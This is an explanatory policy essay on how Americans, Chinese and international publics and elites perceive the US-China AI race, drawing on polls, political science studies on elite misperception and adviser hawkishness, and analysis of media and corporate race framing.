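RAND's 72% includes people who gave a 6, barely above neutral. Counting only the 9s and 10s gives about 45%, close to Pew's 43% for "extremely" or "very" important a year later. The results depend heavily on which answers a pollster counts and which other goals the poll lists. In September 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about several goals for AI policy. Slightly under half of Americans called competing with China extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control, according to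 the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

RAND then looked at who gave the higher scores. It used a regression, a method for estimating how an answer changes with one characteristic while holding others fixed. In simplified form,

score = *a* + *b* × (familiarity with AI) + adjustments for sex, education and age.

Respondents rated their own familiarity with applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars. Among people of the same sex, education and age, those who rated themselves more familiar tended to care more about the United States leading in AI. RAND reports that familiarity made no difference to how much people worried about China leading, although it describes a slight upward slope in the chart. RAND concludes that people value American leadership because they see an opportunity in the technology, and that they fear Chinese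 leadership because of what they think of China in general.

This guess is reasonable and fits image theory, but a flat line could have other causes. People who know AI well may worry more about what a hostile government could do with it but less because they know how strong American companies are, and the two effects could cancel out. Self-rated familiarity is also a rough measure, since a person can use ChatGPT every day and know nothing about AI in weapons or espionage.

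Scores for American leadership rose with familiarity, even though nearly as many people gave a 10 there as for concern about China. So the large number of 10s for concern about China, which left familiar people little room to score higher, does not explain why that line is flat.

A statistical worry is harder to dismiss. RAND's conclusion depends on a difference between two slopes, and the slopes don't necessarily differ just because one is clearly above zero and the other is not. Suppose they are 0.12 and 0.06, each with a margin of error of 0.08. Only the first is distinguishable from zero, but the data are too imprecise to show that familiarity matters more for one question than for the other.

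In a better test, pollsters would ask some Americans how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, and ask others the same about Japan or Germany. If concern about Germany were nearly as high, that would suggest Americans mainly dislike losing. If it were much lower, that would suggest their concern is specific to China, as RAND supposes. It would also help to ask the same respondents for their general opinion of China.

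Most Americans have a hostile general image of China. In the Ronald Reagan Institute's survey of late 2025, 76% called the country an enemy, up from 55% in 2018, and 48% named it, without prompting, as the greatest threat to the United States. But the hostility seems to be getting milder. The share who called China a "strong enemy" fell from 41% in 2023 to 33% in 2025. Pew Research Center has found that fewer Americans now call China an enemy, and that opinions have improved most among Democrats and younger adults.

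If RAND is right, fear of Chinese AI should ease as China's general image improves. Pew's figures on the importance of leading in AI fit this loosely, because Democrats and young people, who have warmed most to China, also care least about beating it. But these groups may care less about leading because they like AI less. About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and people under 30 were more worried than people over 60.

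### What Americans expect a rival to do

Most polls about the AI race cover which country is stronger, but a few cover what people expect other governments to do with their strength. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that in Gallup's 2025 project, 87% of Americans said it was at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% said it was very likely. The question named no country and did not say what would count as an attack, so these respondents were not necessarily expecting war. They could have been thinking of Russian hackers using a chatbot to write better phishing emails rather than a Chinese superweapon. Twenty years is also long enough that people who are quite relaxed about Beijing could sensibly say "somewhat likely".

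In the same Gallup survey, Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons that use AI by 48% to 39%, but supported it by 53% to 32% when asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. Respondents could change their answer without thinking worse of those countries' character. This resembles the security dilemma, since a foreign public that reasoned the same way would want its own weapons once Americans had theirs.

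The best American figures on whether the rival would cooperate date from 2018, when GovAI asked how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on five problems with AI. The average answer was highest, at 48%, for making sure that AI systems follow human values, and lowest, at 40%, for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. Both averages are below the 50% chance that made restraint worthwhile in the first version of the stag hunt. The comparison is loose because the question did not ask about each government separately, and a person who gave a low figure might have expected Beijing to cooperate and Washington to refuse. It would be worth asking again after the summits of 2026, with a separate question about each government's willingness.

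Americans also support measures to slow China's AI development. In the Reagan survey, 65% favoured strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China. When respondents had to choose, 55% gave priority to preventing China's military from developing advanced AI and 36% to letting American companies sell abroad. This suggests that Americans worry about military use in particular, but respondents could not choose a civilian reason for restricting sales, such as protecting American jobs.

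### How other countries see the two powers

In 11 of the 15 countries that Public First polled, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. The exceptions, according to Futurism, were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. The Next Web reports that "a clear majority" in the 11 countries thought China was ahead, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce puts the share at 40% or more in Canada, Britain and France, which may be only a plurality. In Germany, 23% thought the United States was ahead.

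People abroad thought China was winning, but more of them distrusted its AI models than trusted them. Public First calculated each country's "net trust" by subtracting the percentage of people who distrust its models from the percentage who trust them. Japan came first at +22, the United States second at +16 and China tenth at −8. Opinion on China was split, with both strong trust and strong distrust. Distrust doesn't seem to stop most people from using a country's models. Of the 19% of non-Americans who said they distrusted American models, most were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

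This is odd, because China's general image has improved so much. Pew surveyed 36 countries and territories between February and May 2026. People in 25 of them viewed China more favourably than the United States, and people in only six preferred the United States, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The United States had still been ahead the year before. Pew Research Center (2026) attributes the reversal partly to better opinions of China but mostly to worse opinions of the United States, which went to war with Iran alongside Israel during the survey.

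Opinion of the United States has also soured in Europe and Australia. In March 2026 Politico polled six European countries and found that an average of 36% of people saw the United States as a threat to Europe, compared with 29% for China, according to bne IntelliNews' *Europeans fear Washington more than Beijing for the first time, Politico reports* (2026). The Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026) found that 38% of Australians had no trust at all in the United States to act responsibly in the world, while 29% had no trust at all in China, down from 47% in 2021.

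People in many countries like China better than the United States and believe that it has the stronger AI, but still prefer American models. The polls covered different countries, which may account for part of this. Still, RAND's explanation that people judge a country's AI mainly by their general image of the country looks too simple, at least outside the United States. If it were right, Chinese models should have gained trust as American ones lost it. People may separate a government's foreign policy from a company's product. They may also fear different harms from each country, for example that the United States will start a war and that a Chinese app will pass on their data.

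Trusting a company's model is different from trusting its government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, found that people were more likely to trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than to trust the United States or China. Opinions of the United States varied with age and politics. In Nigeria, 82% of adults under 35 trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 65% of those aged 50 or over, and in Europe, supporters of right-wing populist parties were generally more trusting than other people (Pew Research Center, 2025). Some of these Europeans were presumably giving their opinion of Trump, since "the American approach to AI" may mean little more to most people than the president's name.

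### Chinese opinion of American AI

The big international polls provide much less evidence of how people in China see American AI. Public First did not run its poll there. Other researchers have found that Chinese attitudes to AI in general are favourable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) groups China with Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the more optimistic countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion surveys, reports that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain.

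Enthusiasm for AI doesn't show what someone thinks of America, however. An engineer in Shenzhen who loves AI could admire American laboratories, or fear them more because she knows what the technology can do. Abbe judges that Chinese observers have a more negative image of the United States than Americans have of China, which suggests fear if people extend their general image of a country to its AI. But trust in Chinese and American models abroad did not follow the general image of each country, so it is risky to assume that Chinese opinion does.

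The most useful questions would be about intentions. Do Chinese people think the American chip restrictions are meant to weaken China's army or to keep the whole country poor? Do they think American companies would slow down for safety if Chinese companies did? The second question would give a Chinese estimate of *p*, the chance that the rival holds back, and Chinese estimates are the ones Americans know least about.

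Survey answers from China may not show what respondents think. The government controls the press and punishes some kinds of speech, and foreign organisations need official approval to run surveys there. Respondents who can't be sure who will see their answers have reason to stay close to the official line. On most political subjects, that would make them seem more content with their government than they are. It would probably also make them seem more hostile to the United States, since nobody gets into trouble for criticising Washington. But the official line changes, so warmer answers after a friendly summit between Xi and Trump might reflect a change in press coverage more than a change in opinion.

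Researchers can reduce the problem with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half get the same four and a sensitive fifth, such as "American companies can be trusted to develop AI safely". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, then about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it. If only 15% agree when an interviewer asks directly, about half of those who trust American companies are hiding it. The method needs large samples because the answers to the harmless statements add a lot of noise. It also fails if respondents don't believe that their answers are anonymous.

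Insincere answers can still matter politically. If many Chinese people hide a friendly opinion of the United States, each of them will hear mostly hostile opinions and may conclude that few others share theirs. Officials who read the polls or nationalist comments online could make the same mistake and think they have less room to compromise with Washington than they do.

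## What do officials, company leaders and experts believe, and how far do they differ from the public?

Americans who work in foreign policy often misjudge what the public wants. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and four colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 ordinary Americans. The elites came from government, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. In seven rounds between 2004 and 2024, the elites guessed how many Americans held certain views, such as that trade is good for the economy. Across 24 questions, their guesses had almost no relation to the true figures.

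The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. Even those who supported an internationalist policy underestimated how many voters agreed with them, so they weren't simply assuming that voters shared their views. In an experiment about a possible American intervention against an invading army in Africa, public support was 19 percentage points higher when participants read that NATO supported the intervention than when they read that NATO opposed it. The elites' guesses implied a difference of only 4 points. Ordinary Americans guessed public opinion more accurately than the elites did.

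Suppose a senator votes against a rule on AI testing because he thinks his voters would punish him for letting China catch up. The study is a reason for him to check that belief, but it doesn't show which way he is wrong. He may underestimate how many voters would support an agreement with China if he shares the usual stereotype. Someone who thinks voters care only about problems at home, however, might underestimate how many want to win a race.

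Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead as a result. Swartz contrasts this with the views of Donald Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. But they argued that regulation would make the country lose its lead, and a politician can believe that while knowing that voters would accept the loss.

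### Do officials react differently from voters?

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer collected experiments run both on elites, such as legislators or military officers, and on other people. He compared how the two groups reacted to 162 treatments, such as a change in the text they read. After a correction for making so many comparisons, the reactions clearly differed in only 19 cases, or 12%. Officials may misread voters, but this result gives some reason to doubt that they judge a rival country more carefully than voters do.

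*Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found a weakness in this evidence. A treatment that changes nobody's mind will seem to affect both groups equally, and few of the treatments had a clear effect on anyone. Only 28 clearly moved the public, and only 30 clearly moved elites. The two groups reacted differently to 19 of the 30 that moved elites.

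That last result probably exaggerates the gap. Many of the elite samples were small, so some of the strong elite reactions were presumably due to chance and would not appear among the public. When Guntermann and Lenz dropped placebos and non-political treatments and merged similar ones, elite and public reactions differed in 23% of the remaining cases.

Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of elites and the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between them ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986, where 1 would mean that the two groups' answers rose and fell together perfectly across questions. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from elites' demographics rather than from what they learn at work.

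A leader who believes that voters demand a race may react to a Chinese breakthrough much as voters with a similar background do, and he can't assume that his expertise makes him calmer than they are. Experiments on the public are therefore a rough guide to officials' first reactions, but officials also have secret intelligence, colleagues who argue with them, and responsibility for the result.

### How advisers affect decisions

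Presidents rarely decide how to deal with a rival alone. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used the biographies of 1,134 participants to estimate how hawkish each was, meaning how useful and acceptable the person thought military force was.

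When advising presidents, hawks talked more about threats and violence, while doves talked more about diplomacy and the adversary's interests. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely than those at the 20th to recommend a policy of force or conflict. Advisers debated each other in some form in 64% of the meetings the researchers examined for dissent.

The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, such as threats, and 248 were cooperative. In the researchers' statistical model, the expected number of conflictual decisions was more than six times as high for the most hawkish group as for the least hawkish. When the model included the president and the advisers separately, only the advisers' hawkishness clearly predicted conflict. But the data covered only eight presidents, so the model had little chance of detecting a president's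 own influence.

Presidents also choose whom to listen to. Lyndon Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of meetings on Vietnam in 1965 after he opposed escalation. A president who has already decided on a tough policy can invite mostly hawks to meetings, and they will then appear to have caused it. Jost and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing meetings within the same administration and accounting for agenda topics. The result held, though they could not observe what a president privately intended before each meeting.

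In AI, the equivalent might be a meeting about whether to test models jointly with China. If nobody there talks about what Beijing fears, the president may never consider it. But companies make many decisions about testing without asking the president, and an adviser who is hawkish about war might still be cautious about releasing a dangerous model.

Group discussion doesn't necessarily correct people's biases. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and colleagues ran three large experiments on biases that make people more hawkish, such as a tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, and diverse groups did about as well as groups whose members were similar.

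### How close do American elites think China is?

Most American officials and company leaders who have given an opinion say the United States is ahead, whereas more of the public says China is. Trump told reporters in 2026 that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and gave this as a reason to postpone an order on AI. In May 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that American models were the best in the world but that their lead was not long.

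Analysts give slightly more exact figures. The US Commerce Department found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, to be about eight months behind, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites an estimate of about seven months from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and says DeepSeek itself acknowledged a gap of three to six months. These estimates are fairly close, but readers can infer little from them about factory robots or power stations.

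In April 2026 Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said the United States was "on the precipice of losing the AI race", citing China's construction of coal-fired power plants. Barr could accept the Commerce Department's estimate and still expect China to win because it would have more electricity. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that legislators of both parties talk about the race but use it to justify very different policies.

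Officials can also use a lead of any size to argue for speed. At a June event, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that even six days could matter, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (*US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). He said that a country that has a model that finds software flaws six days before its rival does can repair its own systems before the rival attacks them.

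Mast's argument is somewhat persuasive for a tool that finds flaws quickly, if defenders can also repair them within six days. The Cipher Brief argues nearly the opposite, that a lead of a few months is practically meaningless for armed forces. If Mast is right, better estimates of the gap would do little to slow American policy, because he would want to hurry whether the lead was a week or a year.

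The party gap also seems narrower among politicians than among voters. Republican voters care much more than Democratic ones about leading in AI, but politicians of both parties cite the AI race in their arguments. Pew Research Center notes that Joe Biden, a Democrat, emphasised keeping AI away from adversaries such as China, who might use it for cyberattacks or to strengthen their armed forces. Democratic legislators may sound more worried about China than their voters because they deal with these questions at work, or because the argument helps them win Republican votes for a bill.

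All these statements were made to an audience. Mast and Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, were speaking at a conservative think tank about restrictions on chip sales, which look more urgent if the race is close. Trump had a reason to say that the country was leading while he was president. Altman was asking for policies that would help his company. They weren't necessarily lying, but their statements are weaker evidence of what they believe than records of private meetings would be. Jost and colleagues could use such records because the meetings they studied were at least 35 years old.

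### Would Beijing keep an agreement?

American leaders' statements about China's position in the race don't show whether they think Beijing would honour limits on AI. Someone who thinks China is eight months behind could expect it either to keep a promise to test its models or to use the promise to catch up.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks. His explanation of why China negotiates does not require trust, and it leaves open whether China would keep an agreement after catching up. Chinese officials who reasoned the same way would conclude that Washington will take them seriously only once China is no longer behind, which would give them a reason to hurry.

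Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more direct at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He said he would prefer slower progress, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, so that the race would be mainly among companies that could agree to slow down together. Anthropic would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

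Amodei's objection was about enforcement, but Banks seems to distrust the Chinese government itself. He calls China the "biggest adversary" of the United States and the race a moral one. Inspections might satisfy someone who worries only that nobody could detect cheating, but they would do less to reassure someone who thinks the Chinese government is bound to cheat, since he would expect it to evade the inspectors.

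Many employees of AI companies are more hopeful than this, or at least think the attempt is worthwhile. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers from leading companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Someone could sign the letter without trusting Beijing, because good verification tools would reduce the need for trust.

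Experience in government may not settle such disagreements. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested how members of Israel's parliament judged costly signals, acts that involve too much risk or sacrifice to be worth faking. The members' judgments of credibility depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than on their military or political experience. The study's signals were about willingness to fight, so promises to limit AI may work differently. But two veteran American officials could plausibly disagree about the same Chinese offer because their outlooks on foreign policy differ.

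### A survey of American security practitioners

Surveys of people who make or advise on AI decisions are rare, so one from 2026 is valuable despite its small size. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, who answered more than 70 questions between April 30 and July 15. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

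Misuse by adversaries was among the top three threats from advanced AI for 72% of respondents, and 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Even if the 111 people were a random sample, the margin of error on the 54% figure would be about nine points, so it is compatible with an even split.

The practitioners were also worried about the technology itself. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and a level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. When asked to balance speed against safety, the group as a whole leaned towards caution.

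The same group that ranked adversaries as the leading threat preferred caution, and 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that people who fear a rival don't always want to hurry. The public also put human control of AI well above competing with China in the September AP-NORC poll, but the two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show exactly how far practitioners and the public differ.

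The practitioners' opinions also differ from their government's stated policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote a January 2026 Pentagon strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials may be carrying out a policy they privately doubt. But the sample also includes former officials and outside experts, who may be more cautious than the people now in charge.

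The sample may lean towards caution for another reason. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer over 70 questions about it. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. It would help to put the same questions to all congressional committee staff, for example, and to ask whether China would comply with an agreement if inspectors could check most of its data centres.

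### How Chinese elites describe American aims

Chinese leaders say the United States wants to hold their country back. In March 2023 Xi Jinping told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing published that October, makes a similar complaint. It calls for countries to cooperate on AI risks, but it also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that keep others from developing AI.

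A Chinese official could support this view with American speeches and policy, though an American might dismiss it as propaganda. Bessent says that the United States must stay ahead, Mast has compared China to a supervillain, and Washington restricts sales of the chips that Chinese laboratories want most. The official would still have to judge whether the United States wants only to keep a military lead or to keep all of China poor. The Trump administration avoided the Biden years' blanket bans on chip sales, which fits the first aim better.

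The Chinese armed forces call the United States the "strong enemy" partly because of orders from above. In the title of an article that Abbe cites, the analyst Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga writes that Xi "made" the military talk about the United States this way. Officers who use the phrase may believe it, or may be writing what their superiors want to read.

Purchasing records are harder to explain as flattery, because an army that misdescribes its needs gets the wrong equipment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found sustained interest in using AI to detect American ships and satellites. The documents show that Chinese planners are preparing for a possible war with the United States, but not that they want one. American planners prepare for war with China too.

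Chinese leaders also describe AI as dangerous. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Several Chinese scientists have gone further. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in warning that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

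These statements are mildly encouraging for an American who wonders whether Beijing would honour limits, because a government that fears losing control of AI has its own reason to test its models. But the Communist Party also worries about political speech it can't control, so a Chinese law against "unsafe" AI might be mostly about censorship. Yao's signature is evidence that some Chinese scientists share the Western worry about control, but it is weaker evidence of what the party leadership thinks.

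Each side has fewer chances than it once did to check its impressions of the other. Abbe notes that few Americans speak a Chinese language, few Chinese people speak English, and travel between the countries has fallen since 2020. Some China scholars think China understands the West far better than the West understands China. Abbe also quotes David Kang and his co-authors, who dispute that China seeks global dominance and call the prevailing view in Washington "dangerously wrong".

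### Is China racing for human-level AI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The Commission presented the pursuit of AGI as a race with China. Other specialists think Chinese leaders are mainly trying to get AI into wide use.

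Kyle Chan told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in written testimony that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, science, education and government, and are not aiming for AGI. He cites the 2017 national AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative. The State Council's AI Plus document of August 2025 supports his view, since its main numerical targets are for adoption. Intelligent devices and AI agents are to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

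The best evidence that China is pursuing AGI comes from its companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said in interviews that the company's goal is AGI, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's primary objective. China's leaders have not stopped them. If one of these companies succeeded, the government could presumably take control of the result, regardless of its published plans.

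Both sides can also cite an official text from April 2023, in which the Politburo told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and the second might be only a chatbot that can do many tasks. The same sentence of the text also mentions preventing risks.

China's emphasis on wide use of AI may not mean that its government has no interest in AGI. American restrictions have made advanced chips scarce in China, and a government that wanted AGI but couldn't yet get enough chips to pursue it might talk about hospitals and factories, just as an uninterested one would. A secret AGI programme would also not appear in a document like the AI Plus plan.

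Still, the possibility of a secret goal is not enough to support the commission's case. Chinese leaders have announced ambitious technological goals before, including leadership in AI by 2030, so it would be slightly odd for them to hide this one while DeepSeek and Alibaba discuss it openly.

If Chan is right, an American laboratory that spends three more months on testing risks less from the Chinese government than the idea of a race suggests, though it could still lose customers to DeepSeek. Wide use of AI can also be a threat, and an American general might reasonably worry more about a million cheap drones with adequate software than about one highly capable model in Hangzhou. Chan also says that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack.

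How Beijing allocates its scarce chips would be better evidence than its speeches. The commission's view would become more likely if Beijing took chips away from provinces and state companies so that one laboratory could train a much larger model. Chan's view would become more likely if most chips kept going to ordinary cloud services and factories even after supplies improved.

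## How do news coverage and political speech change the image?

Americans learn most of what they know about Chinese AI from journalists and politicians, who often describe it as a race. People can hear this language often without being persuaded by it, so its frequency and its effect on opinion need separate evidence.

### How common is race language?

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some considerations over others. A journalist could present the same Chinese AI model as a step in a race, a cheap product or a security risk. *Mainframes*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked for the "AI competition" frame in more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. It counted any description of AI as a race between governments or companies, including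 phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent".

They also recorded why each writer or speaker used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share wanted to motivate policy change or criticise the frame. In the United States, those who used it to motivate policy change came mainly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The number of articles with the frame grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan.

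A larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), covered 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. Between 2012 and 2020, 125,567 of them mentioned AI, and the competition frame appeared 1,702 times, or in roughly 1.4% of the AI articles. It was more common than the three other frames studied, which were killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush, but more than 95% of the AI articles used none of the four.

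The 1.4% figure is probably too low. The search counted a term such as "arms race" or "rivalry" only if it appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It would probably have missed the sentence "China will overtake the United States in artificial intelligence by 2030", though it might also have wrongly counted a report on schoolchildren who won an AI competition.

Much of the competition was also between businesses. Companies made up 56% of the organisations named in articles with the competition frame, and foreign governments made up 1.4%. PR Newswire, a service that distributes companies' press releases, published 380 of the 1,702 uses. With two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounts for about 30%. Few members of the public read press releases, so these are better evidence of how companies talk than of what shapes the average voter's image of China. The New York Times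 used the killer robots frame slightly more often than the competition frame.

The counts stop in 2020, before the American chip restrictions, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's breakthrough, so race language may well be more common now. Stone (2024), a smaller and later study in *International AI Narratives Research*, suggests that industry uses it most consistently. The study examined 300,000 words of speech about AI from politicians, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers repeatedly framed AI as a journey that is also a race, while campaigners and academics used many different frames. Repetition may make the industry's story easier to remember, but the study doesn't show that it persuaded anyone.

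Comparable counts of Chinese-language coverage are hard to find, but race language does exist in China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that China had its own "Sputnik moment" when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. A count of Chinese articles would be harder to interpret than a count of American ones, because Chinese editors follow official guidance.

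### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week later, after a weekend of alarmed coverage, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and many news outlets repeated the phrase. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry but also said cheaper AI could be a good thing.

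Comparing DeepSeek's R1 model to Sputnik suggests that the United States had fallen behind. No American satellite had reached orbit when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, but R1 nearly matched a model that an American company already sold. Sputnik was also a government project, launched on a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead, while R1 came from a private company that let anyone download the model.

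Many reports also said that DeepSeek had needed less than $6 million to catch up. The figure came from the company's paper on an earlier model, V3, and covered only the final training run. The paper said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. When reports left out that qualification, a reader who compared $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending would have thought Chinese engineers far more efficient than they were.

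Others presented the same release differently. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said it showed that openly available models were overtaking closed ones, not that China was overtaking the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the release made restrictions on chip sales more important. Both readings suited the speaker's company, because Meta gave its models away and Anthropic competed with DeepSeek.

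David Sacks, then at the White House, took R1 as evidence that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so the model can hardly have been his reason, but it gave his administration a new argument for the decision.

Chinese state television showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release. Chinese viewers could take this as recognition for a successful entrepreneur. An American with an enemy image of China might take the same pictures as proof that the company works for the state.

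This coverage seems to have had little lasting effect on how Americans rate their own country's AI, since the Ronald Reagan Institute got nearly the same answers in late 2024 and late 2025. People may have changed their minds for a few weeks in February and then changed them back. They may also have raised their opinion of China without lowering their opinion of the United States.

### How companies promoted the race

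The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the president that America "must win the AI war". Transformer, a publication about AI policy, traces such appeals to 2017 and describes how companies have used them to ask for very different things.

| Company | What its leaders or lobbyists said | What the company wanted |
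|---|---|---|
| Meta (then Facebook), 2018 | Limits on uses such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China | Lighter regulation |
| Scale AI | The country that brings AI into its armed forces fastest will win | More military spending on AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI built on democratic principles must prevail over authoritarian Chinese AI | Faster building of data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
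| Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily if it gets powerful AI first | Tighter restrictions on chip sales |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Fewer restrictions on chip sales |

Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want the United States to win the AI race, but they disagree about whether to sell chips to China. A legislator who accepts that there is a race has therefore learned very little about which policy to support.

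All five companies asked for something that would help their business, but this doesn't prove they were insincere. Someone who believes that AI will decide wars could start a military AI company for that reason. Transformer accepts that some of the people involved are true believers. The case for cynicism is stronger where the message changed with the company's interests. Two years before Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors, he was trying to win over the Chinese government and went for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

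Palladium's opinion article *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that companies describe foreign AI as a threat to Western values to invite regulation they like and avoid regulation they dislike. This would explain why Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, paid for a website to warn that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. The firm's other arguments against the bill are also consistent with this motive, so the website is better evidence of how the firm lobbied than of what its partners believe about China.

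Transformer has interests too. It discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which, according to the same article, helped shape the Biden administration's policy of containing China. The article therefore partly criticizes groups that share its funder, which makes that part more credible. Its criticism of companies that oppose safety rules is less surprising, given that funder.

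### Does the story draw on older fears of Asia?

In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), McInerney argues that the story of an AI arms race is also about racial difference. One of its sources is the "clash of civilisations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's idea that cultures rather than states would be the main rivals after the Cold War. People who see China and the United States as opposite civilisations find it hard to imagine peaceful alternatives to an arms race, because they attribute the rivalry to lasting cultural differences rather than to a dispute that governments could settle.

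McInerney also sees a return of the "Yellow Peril", an old fear among Europeans and Americans that Asians would overrun or control them. Congress passed a law in 1882, partly because of this fear, that barred most Chinese workers from entering the United States. A newer version, techno-Orientalism, portrays Asian people as technically brilliant but cold and machine-like. Newspapers can revive these ideas without openly racist remarks, for example by illustrating an article on Chinese AI with rows of identical faces.

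Others think the language describes real competition. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) says that American officials who warn about losing to China are right to focus on military and economic advantage, since AI will change everything from weapons to medicine. American and Chinese models are close on many tests, and both armies are preparing to use AI against each other, so even an American official with no prejudice would have reason to worry.

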